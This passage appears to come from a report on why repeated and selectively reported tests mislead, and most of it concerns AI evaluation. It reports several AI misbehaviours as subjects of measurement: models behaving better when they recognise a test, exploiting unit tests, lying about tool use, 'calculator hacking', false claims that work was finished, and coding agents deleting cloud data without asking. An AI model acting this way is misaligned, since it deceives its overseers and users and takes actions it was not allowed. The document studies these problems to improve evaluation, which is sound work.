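If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score depends partly on how often it does so. Let $r$ be the share of test cases it recognises, $f_1$ its failure rate on those cases and $f_2$ its failure rate on the rest. Its failure rate in the test is

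$$r f_1 + (1-r) f_2.$$

Suppose the model recognises 90% of the test cases, never fails on those, and fails on 10% of the others. It will fail 1% of the test, but almost 10% of the time in deployment if it rarely mistakes real conversations for tests. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure would normally put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90% of those trials, only about 30 went unrecognised, so the limit on $f_2$, the failure rate on unrecognised cases, is about 10%. Testers who don't know the recognition rate $r$ can't calculate a useful limit. Asking the model whether the transcripts come from a test gives only a rough estimate of $r$, since a model that can recognise a case may not do so during the task or act on it.

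Replacing candidates until one passes makes this worse, because it favours models that are good at recognising tests. Suppose there are two kinds of candidate that would perform equally badly in deployment. Both fail 10% of the cases they don't recognise as tests and none of the cases they do, but one kind recognises half of the test cases and the other recognises 95%. On a test of fifty cases that allows no failures, the first kind passes 8% of the time and the second 78%. If developers draw equally from both kinds and keep the first candidate that passes, they have a 91% chance of keeping the kind that recognises more test cases.

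A repair can have the same effect if the changed model recognises more of the test but is no more reliable outside it. Developers can check for this by running the same cases before and after the repair, with stronger and weaker clues that they are tests. If failures disappear only when the clues are strong, the repair has probably not worked. Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave worse when it detects a simulation, because its actions have no real consequences, and repeated testing would then lead developers to reject a system that might have done well in use.

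ImpossibleBench directly measures how retrying affects exploitation. When models could submit up to ten answers and learn which tests had failed, their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their exploitation rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to exploit a test after honest attempts have failed.

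Developers who repair a model until they see no more exploitation can't be sure that the exploitation has stopped. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

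## Forecasts checked after release

After a model is released, its developer can count how often it misbehaves with users and compare that count with any prediction the developer recorded beforehand. OpenAI has tried this on ChatGPT with a method it calls *deployment simulation*, in which a new model answers messages that real users sent to an older one.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

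*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method in five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
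4. A grading model checks each reply for a fixed list of known misbehaviours. The share of replies it flags in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grading model, with the same instructions, checks the new model's replies to real users.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it never needs an answer that isn't in the log. But it can't show how users respond to the new model, or misbehaviour that develops over several replies. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

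The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the real rates the next day. The outcomes couldn't have influenced the revised forecasts, but a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set.

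### Predicting which problems will get worse

OpenAI already had a test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails more of these prompts than its predecessor, OpenAI can expect it to misbehave more often in use. The researchers compared this test with the simulation on nine categories of harmful content across three model changes.

In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts were right 16 times.

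Part of the difference comes from extremism, a rare category in which no model failed any of the difficult prompts. That test therefore predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts were right seven times. The simulation still did better, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

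Among the large changes, the simulation made one wrong prediction, which made GPT-5.2 look safer than it was. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall from 56 to 38 replies per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

### Predicting how often they will happen

A forecast of the actual rate is more useful than a forecast of only whether the rate will rise or fall, because a developer can compare the forecast rate with a limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 over the three models. For example, if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 in 100,000 are both wrong by that factor.

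The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
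| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. Lies about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

Over the 60 combinations of model and category, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill because some misbehaviours are much more common than others in every model, so repeating the previous model's rates would also rank most categories correctly.

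The researchers therefore used that simple forecast as a second comparison. They scored both forecasts by

$$L = -\big[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $q$ the observed one. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test for an overall improvement gave a p-value of 0.66. So the study found no evidence that the simulation beats assuming that nothing will change.

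This result depends heavily on a few common categories, because the score gives more weight to misbehaviours that affect many replies. The average would have favoured the simulation if the fabricated facts category had been left out. The researchers first entered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was, and they corrected the mistake after seeing the outcomes. In its later system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says the grading model is known to be less precise on fabricated facts.

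The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. This is some evidence that the method helps when a new model behaves differently, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. However, a forecast of no change is certain to do badly on categories chosen because they changed a lot, and nobody can identify those categories before release.

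The simulation also beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The first set of forecasts, registered before release, had a p-value of 0.13.

### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast from simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a fall of about 85%, when in fact the rate more than tripled.

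A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4 itself. Let $r_{5.4}$ be the model's real rate of some misbehaviour, $s_{5.4}$ its simulated rate on its own users' conversations, and $s_{5.2}$ its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the original forecast. Then

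$$\frac{s_{5.2}}{r_{5.4}} = \frac{s_{5.4}}{r_{5.4}} \times \frac{s_{5.2}}{s_{5.4}}.$$

The first factor on the right compares the same model on the same kind of traffic in two environments, so it measures the *environment error*. The second compares two sets of conversations in the same simulation, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The two can offset each other. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by accident.

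The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, a behaviour that depended on a tool. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

Changes in traffic mattered less, but they limit how accurate any forecast can be. For many categories, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than rates typically differed between successive models. Some of that variation came from OpenAI changing a model's instructions while people were using it. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations. The real GPT-5.4 rates come from two weeks in March, and some forecasts might have looked better or worse against a different two weeks.

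### Looking for misbehaviour nobody has listed

The forecasts cover only 20 known categories, so the audit in the third step is meant to find problems outside them. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running the audit on a simulated release of that model.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations. They assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in their sample of 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour at the predicted limit would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only about one of every 200 such samples. The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour.

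The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption about the audit has little support. The audit had found one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about, which doesn't show that it would detect ten examples of something subtle.

### Fewer signs of a test

Real conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The clues in the traditional tests included exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copies mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

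The pattern was similar for mentions of an alignment test in GPT-5.2's reasoning. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A candidate model normally continues conversations that another model began, and the change of style could be a clue that it is being tested. These tests are still better hidden than difficult prompts written by researchers, which is a clear advantage, and they don't require anyone to guess which clues a model might notice.

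### Agents that need working tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. An unreleased model making those calls on live systems could do the damage that the simulation is supposed to forecast, so the researchers had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

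They gave the imitation tools four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that the same command could get the same answer
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which harmless commands could really run
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- access to network services that allowed reading but not writing

In the test of realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

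The researchers had revised both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the simulator's final score partly reflects tuning against this kind of judge. A model-written tool response can also be convincing but wrong, so comparing rates of misbehaviour was a useful additional check. The rates were similar when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation.

In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won less often, 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra's. This may be because a more capable judge detects more differences between the endings.

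OpenAI used the method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company. The simulation predicted that serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use. This supports the method on agents, but some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not tested against a complete change in traffic.

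For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so comparing it with the simulated tasks doesn't isolate the effect of the simulation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This exclusion can't correct for awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

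### When the measurement changes before the check

OpenAI has published forecasts with its releases, but it has not always been able to check them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy before any safeguards outside the model were applied, and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By the next release, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates.

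Such changes can apparently have a large effect on harassment estimates. OpenAI forecast 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported no significant difference from a new simulation of GPT-5.5. The estimate for GPT-5.5 had apparently fallen to a fraction of the earlier 56, even though the model was the same. A developer that improves its simulation can still check an old forecast by running the old grading procedure on the new traffic.

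For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated both the new model and its predecessor and compared the results. If the simulation halves every rate, the ratio between the models will still be right. Before the release, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations to measure the error caused by the simulated environment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

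The forecasts included a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content and a drop of about 30% in false claims that work was finished. OpenAI selected changes that were significant at the 10% level and did not correct for the number of categories. At that level, if none of 20 categories had really changed, up to two would be expected to show a significant change by chance.

### What outsiders can check

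Most of this evidence comes from one company testing its own models on its own data. Outside researchers can't repeat the work because the conversations are private. The study tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, by replaying 100,000 of them with each of three models.

Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT, so their conversations may work less well for forecasting how another company's models behave. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grading model raised the average error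 on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Even with OpenAI's own data, the comparison can't reveal errors that the grading model makes both before and after release. If the model misses half of all lies about tools in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can still match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. To catch such errors, people or a different grading method would have to check a sample of the replies that the model had passed.

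The ChatGPT forecasts also cover only part of what users do. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software built on OpenAI's models, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Misbehaviour could be more or less common in any of these.

Rare failures are a more basic limit. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI suggests sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards, but this only works for risks that some existing conversation could trigger, and a new tool may create risks that none of them contain.

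OpenAI has used findings from the simulations to guide changes to its models and decisions about release. If it keeps changing a model until the simulated rates look good, the simulation, like any test used this way, is no longer held out, and the real rates may be higher than forecast. OpenAI also can't check a bad forecast against real rates if the forecast leads it to hold the model back, so false alarms are harder to find than missed problems.

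### The same check for driverless cars

A company could use crash records to test a driving simulator this way. Suppose the company forecasts 40 injury crashes per 100 million miles for a new version of its software, then drives 50 million miles with that version. If the forecast is right, the expected count is 20 crashes, and the actual count will fall between 12 and 29 about 95% of the time. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the count will exceed 29 about 95% of the time, so the company would probably discover the error.

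Deaths are too rare for the same check. At 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet has a 78% chance of driving the 50 million miles without a death, and at twice that rate the chance is still 61%.

Comparing a fleet's crashes with those of human drivers can show that the cars are safer than people, if the human figures cover similar roads and count the same kinds of crash. But it doesn't show whether the simulator's forecast was accurate. If the cars crash half as often as people, the comparison gives the same result whether the simulator predicted half as many crashes or a tenth as many. To test the simulator, the company would have to publish its forecast before the cars drove the miles, and say which roads and which crashes it covered. If the company updated the software halfway through, it would need a separate forecast for the remaining miles.

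## How tests are repeated and reported in practice

Outsiders can check a forecast published before the outcome, but they can't tell from a score published after testing how many other scores the developer saw first. Researchers and journalists have reconstructed some of this history from leaderboard records, archived web pages and interviews with engineers.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two models whose names the site hides, and picks the better reply. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. A model with score $s_A$ beats one with score $s_B$ with probability

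$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these contests. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models under code names. They attributed ten of these models to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested them shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. Developers could test many variants in private, and the public saw a score only for a version they released.

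The audit shows that Meta tried many candidates, but not how much Meta gained, because the researchers never saw the private scores. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation, but the paper gives its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose themselves. The objection is fair, so the simulation is evidence only that picking the best variant raises the score.

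The researchers also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who is allowed to keep the higher score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

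LMArena estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each gives a similar figure of about 14 points. LMArena says the gain shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. But at the time of the audit, the site published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so the votes that helped a developer choose the winner could also count towards its first public score. If the developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

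Collecting new votes reduces the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the advantage of suiting Arena visitors' tastes. LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but Singh and colleagues argue that developers may be fitting models to the Arena instead. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

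The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit variants. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could submit them. LMArena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

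LMArena first replied on social media, stressing that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison replied that this misses the problem, because the developer can release whichever variant scored highest.

### Old test sets that held up

Developers of image-recognition programs reused the same test photographs for almost ten years. If reuse always did serious harm, their scores should have been badly inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for inflation by building new test sets for two standard collections. For ImageNet, the larger one, they took photographs from the original source, Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, then ran existing programs on 10,000 new images.

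Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images, but the programs stayed in nearly the same order. The relation between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11\times\text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If later programs had improved mainly by fitting the old images, they would have lost part of their advantage on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the programs regained almost exactly their original accuracy.

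In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained most of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy on the new test set. Images tend to be easier when more workers agree with their labels. But with only a few workers per image, some images get high agreement by luck, so the new set was harder than the measured agreement suggested. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points unexplained, some of which might be due to fitting to the old test set.

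Results from competitions were similar. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 contests on the website Kaggle, where contestants see scores on one set of data during the contest and the host uses another set once for the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues for more such contests, acknowledges that reuse did less damage than its authors had expected.

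*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. In about 40% of runs, the search moved to a setting that did worse on new data than an earlier choice. Scoring each setting on many different splits of the data reduced this problem considerably.

The programs' ranking held up better than their scores, as in some of the robot simulators. The top program on the old ImageNet images scored 82.9% on them and 72.2% on the new ones, so it would have passed an 80% bar and then failed it. The test sets were large enough that chance had little effect. With 10,000 images, it moves a score by only about one point either way. The 2019 studies predate today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of web text that may include the test questions and their answers.

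### Rerunning flaky software tests

Software companies automatically repeat a collection of small tests whenever a programmer changes a program, and a failure normally blocks the change. Some tests are *flaky*, meaning they can both pass and fail on the same code, perhaps because of timing. The 2022 review *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* cites reports that about 16% of Google's tests were flaky and that flaky tests caused 13% of failed builds in a sample of open-source projects.

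*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) reports that the most common response to flaky tests is to rerun a failed test several times and accept a single pass. Google reportedly uses 2% to 16% of its testing resources on such reruns. The study warns that the practice may hide real bugs. Reruns won't hide a bug that makes a test fail every time, but if a bug makes a test fail on 30% of runs and the company allows three reruns, the change gets through 99% of the time.

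Bugs hidden by reruns are hard to count because the test eventually passes. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites the closest figure, which comes from nine months of failures in Google's Chromium browser project. If the developers had ignored every failure of a flaky test, they would have missed 76% of the real faults that new changes introduced. This shows that a flaky test's failure can still indicate a real fault. Rerunning should miss fewer faults than ignoring these failures, because it still catches the ones that appear every time.

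Ignoring failures can also become a habit. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) describes developers who lose trust in their tests and add features that contain real failures.

Reruns are also less independent than they look. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. If a poor network connection makes a whole group fail, an immediate rerun will probably fail too, and a rerun an hour later may pass every test, but neither result is much evidence of whether the code works.

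Rerunning failed tests makes some sense for ordinary software, because a program usually does the same thing when given the same input, so an inconsistent result often comes from the test. A language-model agent is itself inconsistent, so rerunning its failed tasks can hide failures that customers will encounter.

### When engineers decide that a car has passed

Developers of self-driving cars combine expensive physical tests with large amounts of simulation, so they often have to decide whether they have tested enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with nine people who develop or test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries. Seven of the companies had more than a thousand employees. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes without fixing the categories beforehand.

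No company had a single rule for when to stop testing. One engineering manager compared results with requirements set before testing began, the closest any interviewee came to describing a fixed pass mark. Others looked at performance and at how many kinds of driving situations the tests had covered. Two said they relied partly on experience when the numbers were inconclusive, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested.

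Two interviewees also described a rule based on *data saturation*. They keep testing until they have collected enough driving data and the car keeps behaving as expected over that distance. One company releases its system in stages, with a mileage target for each. This is a sensible way to catch common problems, but fatal crashes are far too rare to catch this way. The other interviewee said it was hard to know how much road data would be enough.

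Two people interviewed by Song and colleagues described certification tests, in which an outside body decides whether a vehicle meets set requirements. If the vehicle fails, the company may have to repeat or reschedule the test, so its engineers try to find and fix the cause quickly before the next attempt. Song and colleagues don't report how many attempts companies make or whether the certificate lists earlier failures.

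Some failures are hard to fix because engineers can't reproduce them. One tester described critical failures that appeared only occasionally, even under apparently identical conditions, and no interviewee had a general solution. Passing a rerun after such a failure is weak evidence that the fault is gone, as it is when a flaky test finally passes.

Two of the engineers wanted to move suitable tests into simulators to reduce cost and risk. They considered simulation adequate for checking many planning and control decisions, but much less adequate for perception, where shadows, reflections and sensor faults matter. One pointed out that scenarios AI writes to be difficult can be unlike anything that happens on a road. Another said that a driving model may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer, so even a perfect simulation of the original model would test the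 wrong system.

Nine interviews are too few to show how common these practices are. The researchers already knew seven of the participants or had contacts at their companies, and they relied on what participants told them without inspecting test records. Later interviews produced few new themes, which suggests the list of practices is reasonably complete for companies like these.

### Two scores for one model on one day

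A test result also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions the player needs with how many people need.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes. The 99.9% came from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and summarise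 long conversations.

The model can also spend different amounts of effort on reasoning, and the two headline scores come from different settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. Each headline figure is the best score from six settings. Choosing the best score matters little for the Provider Adapter, whose six scores are within about three points of one another, but it matters a great deal for the Standard harness.

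OpenAI had found the main cause in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

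OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex, so the higher score is a better guide to performance in deployment. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and expects a truly general system to manage with a minimal interface. Both arguments are reasonable, because the harnesses measure different things. But OpenAI examined the harness because the score was surprisingly low, and it might not have looked as closely at one that made its model look too good.

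Readers often lost track of which harness produced which score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better, but the outlets credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

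A harness can also fit a system to one particular test. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's memory settings are general features that any developer can use, so they carry less of this risk.

### Scores that changed after publication

Some of the other scores on OpenAI's launch page for Astra changed within hours. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page from 3 September with the version online a day later.

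| Model and measure | First copy | About three hours later | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the software and the run. It said it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance. It was considering changing the score in the last row back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

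The mathematics scores are all consistent with a test of 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 percentage points. If so, Claude Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems, and repeating the test could easily change the score by that much. On a test that small, the choice of which run to publish can affect the reported score as much as a real difference between models.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores, a practice known as *benchmaxxing*. The changes don't prove that OpenAI did this. Some favoured its competitor Anthropic, and OpenAI reversed several that had favoured Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, said that late changes are normal because the model and test set-up are often still changing before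 launch. He would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

### What a reader needs to judge a pass

OpenAI stated on its launch page that each score was the maximum at any level of effort. Readers can therefore tell that OpenAI selected the scores, but not how many runs it selected from. Reuel and Hardy found that the system card, the technical document published with the model, contained almost no details about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Forlini's article covers only one launch, so it can't show how often system cards omit such details.

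A reader needs five kinds of information to judge a pass:

| Information | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Every run and its score, including failed and abandoned runs |
| Variants | How many systems or settings the developers tried, and how the others scored |
| Changes | What they changed in the system, the tasks or the scoring between runs, and whether they had read the failures first |
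| Stopping rule | What they had decided would end the testing, and when they decided it |
| Environment | The simulator, simulated users, harness, reasoning level and exact version of the system |

Under its public testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run at each setting rather than an average, labels the harness, and says when it has left out a reasoning level and why. It tells developers not to use its tests for repeated improvement. It publishes results for a new model within 30 days of its release, and sponsors can't delay them.

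Doing a single run prevents testers from choosing the best of several, but it also hides how much the score would vary between runs. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with a little, and a reader can't tell whether the difference is real or due to chance. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the published table cost more than $17,000. Testers can depart from even a detailed written policy, so a report should describe what they did as well as what they planned.

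Outsiders with access to a test can rerun it to check the description of its environment, but they can't learn the number of attempts that way. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the variants appeared on a public website, and Forlini could trace OpenAI's changes because an archive had saved the page. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every variant, which is possible because its operators run the test themselves. When a company tests its own system in its own simulator, only its logs show how many attempts it made.

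## Cases where a pass did not hold, and the rules that followed

Some of the most detailed records of retesting come from lawsuits and product recalls, because courts and regulators can order a company to hand over test logs that outsiders would otherwise never see. These cases show that a failure can happen, and often how it arose, but not how common such failures are, because nobody investigates all the products that passed a test and caused no trouble.

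### Drug batches that passed at the second attempt

In 1992 the US government sued the drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Inspectors had been criticising the company's methods for at least four years. Much of the dispute was about what a manufacturer may do when a batch fails a test. Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled on the case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, in February 1993.

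An *assay* measures how much active ingredient a sample contains. A typical requirement is a result between 90% and 110% of the intended amount. If an assay at Barr gave a result outside the limits and the laboratory found no mistake, two other analysts retested the same sample. When both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits. A batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% would pass, because the average is 90.3%. If the average was outside the limits, Barr took a new sample from the batch.

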